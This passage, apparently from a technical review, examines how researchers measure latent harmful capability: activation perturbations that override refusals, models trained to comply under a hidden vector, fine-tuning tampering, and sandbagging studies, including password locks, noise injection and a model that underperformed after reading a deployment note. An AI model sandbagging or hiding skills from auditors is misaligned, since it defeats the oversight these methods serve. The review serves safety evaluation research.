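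A random vector is useful as evidence of a latent capability because it can't supply the answer. It is drawn without regard to the request, and even picking the best of 1,000 vectors for a request adds only about ten bits of information, as much as ten yes-or-no choices. If the model then writes a coherent page about the subject, the content comes from the model. This is stronger evidence than we get from a perturbation fitted by search to a particular output, like the one that makes a digit classifier label a 7 as an 8.

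The judges in these experiments rated whether answers were harmful and complied with the request, not whether they were accurate, so plausible but useless instructions could count as a success. Gu and colleagues illustrate their method with a one-sentence answer that announces a guide but contains no instructions. They also limited answers to 50 tokens when they assembled their published set of successful cases, which leaves little room for a complete procedure. If vectors mainly affect an answer's first few tokens, a short distance to compliance may show only that a small perturbation can change the opening sentence.

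Tests of general ability give some reason to expect accurate answers. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3 70B, its score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 percent on MMLU and from 91.2 to 90.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The scores of the largest models from the four other families changed by at most 1.5 points on these two tests. All five models lost between 1 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some of its questions are about conspiracy theories and misinformation, so it is closer than the other tests to subjects that chat models treat with caution.

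The results of Li and colleagues are less clear. They describe the effect of their vectors on ability as minimal, but Llama-2 7B lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU, and Qwen 7B's score rose by as much as 12.3 points with one vector. A vector for an unrelated trait is unlikely to have added to Qwen's knowledge, so the test was probably also measuring something other than knowledge, such as whether the model gave its answers in the expected form. Gemma 7B scored 22 percent with and without steering. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so this test could not have detected a loss of knowledge in that model.

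All of these tests use questions that the models already answer. Testing how accurately a model answers questions it would normally refuse requires refused questions with known answers. In 2025, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse questions about harmless subjects, such as mathematics and biology, then used eight established jailbreaks to bypass the refusals and marked the answers. The jailbroken models were consistently less accurate than the original models, and accuracy in mathematics fell by up to 92 percent. They named this loss the "jailbreak tax".

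Most of those jailbreaks work by changing the prompt, sometimes drastically, so an activation vector could reduce accuracy by more or less than they do. The same design would work for vectors, because the experimenter knows how well the model did before it learned to refuse. Recording compliance and accuracy at each vector length would give two distances, one at which the model stops refusing and one at which it answers correctly. Even if accuracy never returned to its original level, the skill could still be intact, since the vector that ends the refusal may also disrupt the calculation.

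## Models trained to refuse alike but to give way at different distances

Ordinary chat models differ in knowledge, safety training and activation scale, so when one stops refusing under a smaller perturbation than another, it is hard to say why. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (June 2026), Enyi Jiang, Anders Gjølbye, Yibo Jacky Zhang and Sanmi Koyejo removed most of these differences by training a modified version of each of three small open chat models. Each modified version refuses harmful requests as the original does, but complies when someone adds a particular small vector to its activations.

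### Building in a short distance

The three original models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Jiang and colleagues first made a harmful version of each by fine-tuning it to answer harmful requests. The vector points from the original's average activation on harmful requests to the harmful version's average, and its length is 6 percent of the activation norm. They added it to the activations at every token in one middle layer.

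They then trained the modified model, which they call "dissociated", to refuse without the vector, to comply when it was added, and otherwise to keep its outputs close to the original's. The training also pulled its middle-layer activations towards those of the harmful version. Adding the vector then raised compliance by 92 percentage points in Gemma, 91 in Llama and about 80 in Qwen, but hardly changed the behaviour of the original models. By design, the distance to harmful compliance in the dissociated models is therefore at most 6 percent at that layer.

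### Tests without a perturbation

The table compares each original with its dissociated version. Most of the requests come from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with its own judging model.

| Measurement (original / dissociated) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, plain harmful requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Compliance, jailbreak prompts | 7% / 0% | 0% / 33% | 20% / 27% |
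| Compliance, best perturbation found, size 6% | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Compliance, random perturbation, size 6% | 1% / 0% | 5% / 1% | 12% / 7% |
| Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |
| The same, with unfamiliar training data | 20 / 13.3 | 11.7 / 5 | 18.3 / 5 |

On plain harmful requests, the dissociated models look slightly safer than the originals. All six models answered at least 96 percent of harmless requests and all seven factual questions correctly. The jailbreak results differ more, but not in a consistent direction. Jiang and colleagues attribute these differences to chance, since there were only 15 jailbreak prompts. The dissociated Llama complied with five that the original refused, which gives a p-value of 0.0625. That is the lowest p-value possible when two models differ on only five prompts, so the test was too small to show that the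 dissociated Llama is no easier to jailbreak than the original.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell the original model's refusals from its compliant answers. It separated the two almost perfectly in both the original and the dissociated model. This is not very surprising, because the probe reads activations from the answer, and the dissociated model's refusals resemble the original's.

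The two versions' activations differ at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. On a scale where the original's average activation is 0 and the harmful version's is 1, the dissociated models scored 0.98 or 0.99 at the middle layer, even on requests they then refused. By the last layer, their scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.41. Measuring this token's activation on this scale would have separated the models without any perturbation. Jiang and colleagues object that an auditor could not construct the scale without a harmful version of the model, which takes fine-tuning. However, the audit they recommend also requires the weights, and an auditor with the weights can make a harmful version.

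### Tests with a perturbation

The most demanding test searched for a perturbation of the same size as the built-in vector without being given the vector's direction. Across 100 harmful requests, the perturbations it found made the dissociated models comply 54 to 86 percent of the time and the original models 3 to 48 percent. The 48 percent was for Qwen, whose original model was already close to complying.

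Random perturbations of this size never produced more than 12 percent compliance. This rules out general fragility at that size, but it is little evidence that the weakness is unusual, because a random perturbation has only a small component along any one direction. A random perturbation four times as large, 24 percent of the norm, still had no effect on the dissociated Gemma and Llama models, but it produced 92 percent compliance in the dissociated Qwen model at the most affected layer. The experiment used one random direction per layer, so the Qwen result may be an unlucky draw or a sign that Qwen is fragile to large perturbations in general.

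Pushing the activations with increasing strength along the harmful direction comes closest to measuring a distance. At 3 percent of the activation norm, the dissociated Llama complied with 75 percent of requests. The original Gemma and Llama models stayed at or below 8 percent at every layer and every strength up to 24 percent. Along this direction, the original Llama was therefore at least eight times as far as the dissociated Llama from complying with half of the requests, though it may be closer along some other direction.

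Jiang and colleagues also copied activations between models. On 60 harmful requests, they replaced the original model's middle-layer activations with the dissociated model's, and the original's later layers then generated the answer. Compliance was 17 percent in Gemma, 55 percent in Llama and 43 percent in Qwen, compared with 0, 2 and 13 percent when they copied in the original's own activations. Nearly all the answers were coherent. The original's later layers had received none of the new training, so they could already turn such an activation into a harmful answer.

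*Representational Inertia* (2026) reports a similar effect in the other direction. Copying activations from a base model into its fine-tuned descendant restores behaviour that the fine-tuning had suppressed, even though many fine-tuned layers still run after the copy. Both results suggest that fine-tuning leaves much of the mechanism for the old behaviour in place.

### How soon fine-tuning breaks a model

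Enough fine-tuning on harmful examples makes any small open model harmful, so Jiang and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. They checked compliance every five steps and defined the onset as the first step at which it reached 80 percent. In all three runs, every dissociated model had reached the threshold by the first check, at step 5, while the originals took 10 to 25 steps. Each step used four examples, so the dissociated models needed at most 20 examples and the originals needed 40 to 100.

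The dissociated models might have had an advantage because they had already trained on similar examples. Their lead remained in all three families with a dataset that none of the models had trained on, though in Gemma it shrank from a factor of 2 to 1.5.

Within each family, the model with the shorter activation distance also had the earlier onset. The two measures disagreed across the three original models. Qwen gave way most often to the searched perturbations, followed by Llama and then Gemma, but on the first dataset Qwen took the most training steps to reach onset and Gemma the fewest. On the unfamiliar dataset, Gemma took the most and Llama the fewest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that an evaluator cannot substitute one measure for the other when comparing models from different families.

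An onset also depends on the training settings. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data until it passed 60 percent on their measure. This took 293 steps at the lowest learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights) and 40 at the highest. This sevenfold difference exceeds the largest gap between an original model and its dissociated version. Comparing two models at the same learning rate avoids part of the problem, but an onset of "10 steps" means little without the training settings.

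Rosati and colleagues also changed the onset without changing the model's answers, by enlarging the strongest directions of a few weight matrices and adding layers that cancelled the effect. This is a version of the rescaling described earlier. With a large enough factor, ordinary training became unstable and the model collapsed before it learned anything, but smaller factors could make training faster. The researchers proved that someone who understands the change can undo it by making the model larger, and that the resources this takes grow linearly with the model's size. A late onset can therefore come from how the weights are written, even if the harmful skill is unchanged.

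In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched over 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and tampering method. They tested 21 open models with nine methods, most of them forms of fine-tuning, and counted only results in which the model lost at most a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

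Without the limit on lost ability, maximising harmfulness reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent. A model can therefore pass a compliance threshold while losing most of the ability that would make its compliance dangerous. An onset defined by compliance, like the one in the table, does not measure this loss.

### The Latent Vulnerability Score

To summarise the activation experiments, Jiang and colleagues propose a Latent Vulnerability Score, or LVS. For a perturbation d at layer ℓ, it is

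LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖d‖) + ξ),

where y is the model's ordinary answer, y′ is its answer after the perturbation, and S is a harmlessness score from another model. The constant ξ is tiny and prevents division by zero. A layer's LVS is the median over the test requests.

In most comparisons, a search chose changes to the activations, and each entry could change by at most 0.1 percent of the largest entry anywhere in the prompt. At the middle layer, the dissociated Llama scored 0.71 and the original 0.23. The dissociated Qwen scored 0.22 and the original 0.08, and the dissociated Gemma scored 2.5 times as high as its original. A request-by-request comparison showed a clear difference in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen the difference was 0.035, with a 95 percent interval from −0.10 to 0.22, so it could be zero.

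The LVS depends on the units of the activations. If harmlessness drops by 3 after a perturbation of norm 2, the LVS is 3 / log(1 + 2), or about 2.7. If the model's activations were ten times as large and its later layers adjusted to compensate, every answer would stay the same, but the equivalent perturbation would have norm 20 and the LVS would be 3 / log(1 + 20), or about 1.0. If the activations were ten times smaller, the LVS would be about 16. The scale of the harmlessness score is also arbitrary, and doubling it doubles the LVS.

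Jiang and colleagues are aware of the first problem and advise comparing scores only within one architecture. In the dissociated models, the LVS at the embedding layer, where tokens first become vectors, reached 25.4 in Llama and 20.5 in Qwen but stayed below 1 in Gemma. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the embeddings and disregard it.

Even within one architecture, the score depends on prompt length, because the norm in the formula covers the whole prompt and grows with the number of tokens. If each token's perturbation has norm 0.2, the total norm is 1 for 25 tokens and 2 for 100. The same drop of 3 in harmlessness then scores 4.3 on the shorter prompt and 2.7 on the longer one.

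The budget of 0.1 percent can also allow a perturbation larger than 0.1 percent of the activation's Euclidean length. That percentage is the limit when all the entries are equal in size. In the lopsided activation described earlier, with one entry of 64 and 4,095 entries of 1, every entry may change by up to 0.064, so the perturbation can reach 4.5 percent of the length.

A more basic difficulty is that the LVS measures the damage done by a perturbation of a given size, whereas a distance is the size needed to do a given amount of damage. If one model gives way suddenly at norm 2 and another at norm 6, perturbations of norm 1 give both an LVS of zero, and perturbations of norm 8 give both the same positive score, provided that the damage is equal. Only perturbations with norms between 2 and 6 distinguish the two. And when an original model and its dissociated version receive perturbations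 of about the same norm, dividing by the norm has almost no effect on the ratio of their scores. The ratio of 3.1 for Llama then means roughly that harmlessness dropped three times as far in one version as in the other.

A model that is already harmful has little harmlessness to lose, so its LVS can be close to zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Dolphin, a Llama-3-8B model retrained to drop its refusals, scored 0.35 at the middle layer, while the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 3.48. Ranking the two models' safety by these scores would put Dolphin first. At the last layer the order was reversed, with 201 for Dolphin and 0 for the ordinary model.

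### Other scores from 2026

*CLEAR* (2026), a paper on a method for making safety training more robust, likewise plots the change in harmlessness against the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The plot compares defences on one Gemma model, so differences in scale should matter less.

Several other measures avoid absolute lengths. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) adds random noise in proportion to the standard deviation of the activations, so the noise grows with their scale. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) compares how strongly the later layers carry a safety-related direction to the output with how strongly they carry random directions. The comparison is a ratio, so a common scale cancels. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a fixed collection of steering interventions and measures how unlikely refusal becomes, so the result depends on the collection. *RAS* (2026)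 uses the angles between activations and a refusal direction. These angles do not depend on length, but the score is not a distance because it is computed without any perturbation.

*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) sets the strength for each concept at the 25th percentile of the strengths at which that concept is ordinarily active, because typical strengths differ between concepts by orders of magnitude. Activating a single concept lowered the refusal score by up to about 30 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, but by only about 2 percent in Qwen3.5-9B. For some concepts, refusal fell and then rose again as the strength increased, so a test at one strength could miss the effect.

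### A shorter distance without more ability

The dissociated models saw harmful answers in training and may have learned something from them, and seven factual questions could hardly show whether they did. But the originals probably already had the ability to write such answers. After at most 25 steps of fine-tuning, they complied with 80 percent of requests that were not in the training data, and 100 examples are too few to teach the contents of so many different answers. The experiment with copied activations also suggests this, since the originals' own later layers wrote the harmful answers. As far as these experiments show, both versions had about the same ability, and training made it easier to elicit in one of them.

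As in the linear example from the first section, a larger gradient shortens the distance without changing the score, so the model can refuse exactly as before. An evaluator who inferred greater knowledge from the shorter distance would be wrong about these models, and could not detect the mistake from the distance alone.

Vulnerability to jailbreaks also varies among models that nobody trained to be vulnerable. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made two safety-trained versions of each of 75 one-billion-parameter base models, using the same safety examples in a different order. The base models came from 25 collections of training text, with three pretraining runs per collection that differed only in random seed. The choice of text explained 49 percent of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded on the finished models.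 The pretraining run explained another 32 percent and the order of the safety examples 19 percent, so about half of the variation came from chance.

Chance had even more effect on which prompts worked. Nearly the same prompts worked on two models from the same pretraining run, with a correlation of 0.98. For models from different runs on the same text, the correlation was 0.81, hardly higher than the 0.78 for models trained on different text. Chang and colleagues used prompts instead of activation vectors, but if distances vary in a similar way, a modest difference in distance between two models may be due only to their random seeds.

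### What it means for audits, and five released models

Jiang and colleagues worry that an auditor who only watches a model's answers would approve both versions, and that anyone who downloads the weights could then use an easy mechanical change to make the dissociated one comply. They do not claim that the dissociated models know more. They recommend that auditors perturb a model as well as question it, with random perturbations as a control. A search for jailbreak prompts also broke the dissociated model sooner in the one model family where they tried it, so people without access to the weights may be able to exploit the weakness too.

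However, for someone who has the weights and intends harm, fine-tuning on 20 examples is not much easier than fine-tuning on 100. The shorter distance could matter more to people who adapt a model for ordinary purposes and weaken its refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful. Fine-tuning both original and dissociated models on such data and comparing the results would test this directly.

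Jiang and colleagues tested five released models on 60 harmful requests to see whether the weakness occurs outside their original setup. They had no harmful versions of these models from which to derive a steering direction, so they steered each model along its own refusal direction, towards harmless requests.

| Model | No perturbation | Searched perturbation | Random control | Steering, 6% | Random steering |
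|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin-2.9-Llama3-8B | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Only Qwen2.5-7B complied significantly more often under a chosen perturbation than under a random one, and only with steering. It complied with 16 requests when steered along the refusal direction and with 8 when steered in a random direction. Dolphin complied with most requests whatever the perturbation, so it has no hidden weakness to find. Jiang and colleagues therefore present the dissociated models as proof that such a gap can exist, and do not claim that ordinary training produces it. All the models they tested have 9 billion parameters or fewer.

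Despite their low rates, the other released models may be close to complying by another measure. The strongest steering in the survey was 12 percent of the activation norm. Gu and colleagues overcame most refusals in a closely related Llama model with vectors that they chose using gradients and that were as long as the activation itself. The RR model, which its developers had trained to resist changes to its activations, never complied in the survey, but it was among the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues made harmful with little loss of ability.

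The choice of method can also reverse an audit's conclusion. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent open models with their predecessors by editing the weights to remove refusal. In Gemma-4-31B, an edit based on a single refusal direction left refusals at their original level, which would have suggested that the model was robust, but the model did not show this resistance to an optimisation-based method. The paper recommends using at least one method of each kind, several random seeds, two or more judges, requests from more than one source, and a check that the edited model has kept its abilities.

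## Hidden skills and random noise in the weights

Researchers can be sure that a model has a hidden skill if they trained the model to hide it. Sandbagging is underperforming on a test despite having the ability to do better. In these experiments, the models sandbag because the experimenters trained them to, told them to or gave them an incentive to, so the experimenters can measure how well each model does when it isn't sandbagging.

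### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. The score with the password shows how much ability an elicitation method should recover without it.

In their terms, a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the capability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. The password counts as reasonable because it contains nothing about the task.

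They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions, without the password. On programming and mathematics problems, which need long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, where the answer is one letter, it took a few hundred. They suggest that a longer answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise. So the difference in the number of examples probably reflects the form of the answers, and doesn't mean that the MMLU knowledge was hundreds of times farther away.

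The demonstrations can't have taught the models much of what they recovered. Solutions from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others just as well. Solutions written by Llama 7B, a weaker model, brought the locked models above Llama 7B's own score, though often well below the score they reached with the password. Even when the demonstrations were the poor answers that the locked models had learned to imitate, scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

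The number of demonstrations needed to unlock a hidden skill also depends on how the model came to hide it. In a toy task with small networks, Greenblatt and colleagues compared models that learned the skill first and the lock afterwards with models that learned both together from the start. The models that learned both together needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. Since both groups had the same skill, the number of demonstrations partly measured the lock.

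### Moving one coordinate

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on models with hidden capabilities and found that fine-tuning brought out the capabilities but adding steering vectors did not. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report and revise this result in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*.

Researchers computed the direction from a model's average activation when locked to its average activation when unlocked. At a few chosen layers, they set each activation's coordinate along this direction to the unlocked value, rather than adding a vector along it. In eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. It worked nearly as well on two of the locked models released with the *Elicitation Game*, but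 recovered only 44 percent in a third. Doing the same along a random direction recovered nothing in the eleven models. The new coordinate is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answers.

In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the coordinate was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked, a distance of 96. As Le and colleagues moved the coordinate from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low, rose steeply and then levelled off. The midpoint of the rise was about 61 percent of the way across, a push of about 59. Setting the coordinate to zero covers only 29 percent of the distance, but it recovered 26 percent of the hidden performance. A steep rise at 61 percent would suggest a smaller recovery, so the threshold may be less sharp than it looks, or the two experiments may have changed different layers.

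Le and colleagues say additive steering failed earlier because it neither sets the coordinate nor reaches the unlocked value. But if the coordinate is near −28 for every locked prompt, adding 96 along the same direction has almost the same effect as setting it to 68. The earlier vectors may have pointed in other directions, or they may have been too short to have much effect, as on the activation plateaus described earlier.

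The method also needs a reference. For the locked models, it came from running the model with its password, which an outside tester would not have. Two to five pairs of locked and unlocked activations were enough to compute a direction, and one computed from school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous subjects. But the direction did not transfer between kinds of sandbagging. The direction for models fine-tuned to sandbag was nearly perpendicular to the one for models prompted to sandbag.

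Deleting part of a computation can also bring out a skill, and it is even less likely to supply an answer. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, told four models to answer incorrectly and looked for the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, whose links to related heads weakened most. They then set those heads' output to zero at the last token of the prompt. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, this recovered more accuracy than deleting the same number of random heads did on average. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. The size of this perturbation is measured in heads, so there is no obvious way to compare it with a push of 59.

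### Adding noise to every weight

Random noise requires neither the correct examples that fine-tuning needs nor the reference that steering needs. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added an independent random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They increased σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated this with five sets of random numbers. They expected noise to make an honest model worse, but thought it might disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before it damaged the hidden skill.

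They summarised each test with an improvement ratio,

φ = m / b,

where b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy at any noise level. A ratio of 1 means that noise never helped.

| Model and test | Ratio, honest | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 1.00 | 1.27 |
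| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B with a password lock, WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The sandbagging models in the first four rows had instructions to get many or most answers wrong, but Mistral Large did not. While working on the task, it read a note saying that developers would not deploy a model that did too well at arithmetic, and its accuracy on 30 problems fell to about 67 percent. Two noisy versions of the model solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. The note's effect was fragile, since deleting one phrase from the prompt also restored full performance.

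Across all 24 combinations of model and test, the highest ratio for an honest model was 1.14 and the lowest for a sandbagging one was 1.18. The two groups don't overlap, but the gap between them is only 0.04. Honest models often score slightly above 1 because m is the best of about 500 attempts, some of which are bound to score higher by chance.

A large gain from noise is strong evidence that a skill exists. Like a random steering vector, the noise can't supply the answers, because choosing the best of 500 attempts adds at most nine bits of information. The result also didn't usually depend on a lucky draw. When Tice and colleagues used one set of random numbers instead of five, the sandbagging model still beat the honest model's best ratio 82 percent of the time.

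Noise is a very inefficient way to find a short perturbation, though. On MMLU, the best noise level for Mistral-7B was 0.0004. Across about 7 billion weights, noise at that level forms a vector of length 0.0004 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 33, but its component along any fixed direction is typically only 0.0004. If a single direction caused the improvement, a change along that direction alone could have the same effect and be about 84,000 times shorter. The length of successful noise is therefore an extremely loose upper limit on how far the weights must move to bring out the skill.

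### What a ratio of ten means

Much of the difference between Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 and Mistral-7B's 2.48 comes from dividing by a small number. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so a ratio of 10.29 is possible only if the model started below 9.8 percent. A rise from 7 to 72 percent, for example, would produce it. The same 65-point gain from a start of 25 percent would give a ratio of 3.6.

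A starting score of 7 percent is also below chance, since guessing among four options gives 25 percent. Noise that only made the model stop following its instructions and guess would therefore raise the score by a factor of 3.6 without drawing on any hidden skill. But a model that avoids the right answer 93 percent of the time must usually be able to identify it, so its score before any noise is already evidence of the skill.

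In another experiment, Tice and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to get at most x percent of the science questions right and varied x. The model could get about 75 percent right. If it followed the instruction exactly and noise then restored its full accuracy, the ratio of accuracy with noise to accuracy without it would be 7.5 for x = 10 and 1.25 for x = 60, even though the model and its skill are the same in both cases.

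Honest models face the opposite limit. A model that already scores 80 percent can't have a ratio above 1.25, however noise affects it, so part of the gap between honest and sandbagging ratios comes from the models' different starting scores. Le and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the share of the hidden performance that a method recovers, (m − b) / (u − b), where u is the unlocked score. In the example with Llama-3-8B, full recovery gives 100 percent for either value of x. But someone testing an unknown model doesn't have u, so they can't calculate this share.

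The improvement ratio measures the largest gain anywhere between σ = 0 and σ = 0.01, but not the σ at which that gain occurred, so it is also not a distance. Two models that recover equally well get the same ratio, even if one recovers at σ = 0.0004 and the other at σ = 0.008.

### Two scales for the noise

Measuring distance by σ instead raises the problem of units again. Noise with σ = 0.001 is 5 percent of the typical weight in a matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, but 50 percent if their standard deviation is 0.002. Scaling one layer up and the next down to compensate would change these percentages without changing the network's function.

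The paper also uses two kinds of noise. For the models that had instructions to underperform, the researchers changed the weights directly. For the password-locked models and Mistral Large, they used low-rank adapters, which are faster to run. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix, and the researchers put the noise into B and A. Since the two noise terms multiply, the change to the weights grows with the square of the adapter's σ. To compare the scales, the paper uses

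σ_adapter = r^¼ × √σ_direct,

where r is the adapter's rank, the number of columns in B, which was 8 throughout. A direct σ of 0.01 becomes 0.168 on the adapter scale. In the other direction, an adapter σ of 0.01 corresponds to a direct σ of only 0.000035, nearly 300 times smaller than the number suggests.

The scale used to report noise can reverse a comparison between models. The best noise level was 0.0052 for a password-locked DeepSeek model and 0.0004 for Mistral-7B on MMLU. If both numbers are on the direct scale, the DeepSeek model needed 13 times as much noise as Mistral-7B. If 0.0052 is instead the adapter's own σ, it converts to about 0.00001 on the direct scale, or about one-fortieth of the Mistral-7B level.

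The conversion between adapter noise and direct noise is also approximate. Each entry of the product of the adapter's two noise matrices has variance rσ_adapter⁴, where r is the adapter's rank and σ_adapter is the standard deviation of the noise in each matrix. Matching this to the variance of the direct noise would give σ_adapter = √σ_direct / r^¼. Tice and colleagues instead assume an extra factor of r², which makes the product's entries typically eight times as large as the direct noise they are supposed to match. They support this choice by showing that the two kinds of noise had similar effects on one model and one test, but other models may need a different conversion.

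### A test against models built to fool the testers

Sandbagging produced by prompts or simple locks may be easier to disrupt than sandbagging designed to escape notice. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test run by the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. One team prepared five models. Two hid skills, and three were honest but behaved oddly in other ways. A second team had to work out which models were hiding skills. It classified one of the five correctly with access only to their answers and activations, and two after it was also allowed to train them.

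After the game, the researchers used low-rank adapters to add noise to the weights of the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, and tested them with and without their passwords. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 when the models were sandbagging and 1.038 when they were not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the standard deviations were 0.116 and 0.076. If the ratios were normally distributed, a randomly chosen ratio from a sandbagging case would exceed one from a non-sandbagging case only about two times in three.

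These ratios are much lower than Tice and colleagues', but the models had less room to improve. Cedar scored 75 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, without its password and 90 percent with it, so a full recovery would be a ratio of only 1.2. Noise produced a ratio of about 1.25, which would put the noisy model slightly above its password score. The noise therefore seems to have brought out everything the model was hiding.

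More seriously, noise also improved Oak's scores on tests where it had not been trained to sandbag. Fine-tuning it to sandbag on computer security puzzles had slightly worsened its reasoning on these other tests as a side effect. Taylor and colleagues compared each improvement ratio with how far the model's score had fallen below that of the original model, Llama-3.3-70B. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was about the same with and without the password. They conclude that noise detects under-elicitation in general, meaning any failure to show what a model can do, rather than deliberate hiding specifically.

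The correlation probably overstates the link, because both quantities are calculated from the model's score without added noise. If that score is low by chance, the model's drop looks larger and its ratio is higher. But the main finding doesn't depend on the correlation, since the unlocked models improved as well.

### Training on one example

Fine-tuning worked much better. For each test, the testers chose one problem that the model usually failed and trained the model on a single correct solution, written by a stronger model, for up to 64 passes. They kept the version that did best on the whole test. The table includes the original Llama-3.3-70B, from which both sandbagging models came, and two honest models. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

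| Model and test | Before training | With password | After one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Cedar, security puzzles | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Oak, security puzzles | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Original Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA Diamond | 50% | – | 55% |
| Original Llama-3.3-70B, security puzzles | 57% | – | 63% |
| Baobab (honest), GPQA Diamond | 55% | – | 65% |
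| Llama-3.1-8B (honest), BIG-Bench Hard | 61% | – | 71% |

Cedar and Oak reached or passed their password scores every time. Oak's score rose 23 points above its password score, so the training did more than undo the part of the lock that the password opens. This makes the original model a better comparison than the password score. After training on one example, the original model solved 63 percent of the security puzzles and Oak solved 64 percent, so Oak seems to have recovered everything the original could do.

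The honest models also improved, by as much as 10 points on these tests. After seeing Baobab, an honest model, gain 10 points on GPQA Diamond, the testers still wrongly believed it was sandbagging. Cedar gained 9 points on a programming test where it was hiding about 4. On the tests in the table, only sandbagging models gained 17 points or more, so a very large gain is evidence of sandbagging, but a gain of about 10 points could come from either kind of model.

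One example can also supply the skill being tested, as happened with tic-tac-toe. Baobab's score against a perfect player rose from 28 to 98 percent with one example. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could succeed by copying the moves in the demonstration. A large gain on this test is therefore almost no evidence of what the model could do before.

Training on one example also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of weight change. The testers tuned the learning rate by hand for each model so that the model learned the chosen problem partway through training, and the rates differed by up to a factor of four. Two models that each needed one example may have had weight changes of very different sizes.

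### When nothing happens

The experimenters could confirm that all these models had a hidden skill, so every failure to bring it out is a false negative. Noise failed on all eleven of Le and colleagues' password-locked models, although it had improved both of the locked models that Tice and colleagues tested. Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on a reasoning example, which raised its reasoning score by 7 points but had no effect on its hidden skill at security puzzles. They also trained the sandbagging models to stop refusing harmful requests, which almost eliminated refusals but did not bring back the hidden skills.

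Setting coordinates did not work on a different kind of lock, circuit-breaking, which trains a model to divert its activations whenever a certain subject comes up. When Le and colleagues set the coordinate in such a model, later layers diverted the activations again, and the model did not produce coherent text. If they had known nothing about how the model was trained, they could not have distinguished this result from a missing skill.

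None of the noise experiments included a model that lacked the skill. The honest models in Tice and colleagues' comparison had the same knowledge as the sandbagging ones but answered as well as they could. They provide some indirect evidence, because each failed some questions and noise never raised their average ratio above 1.14. The auditing game allowed a more direct comparison. One of its honest models, Yew, was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with 300 extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a large model performing suspiciously badly. The testers were 95 percent confident that it was sandbagging. Adding noise to Yew and Cedar would have compared a model that could not do better with one that was underperforming on purpose, but the researchers ran the noise test only on Cedar and Oak.

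## Random weight changes that appear to improve a model

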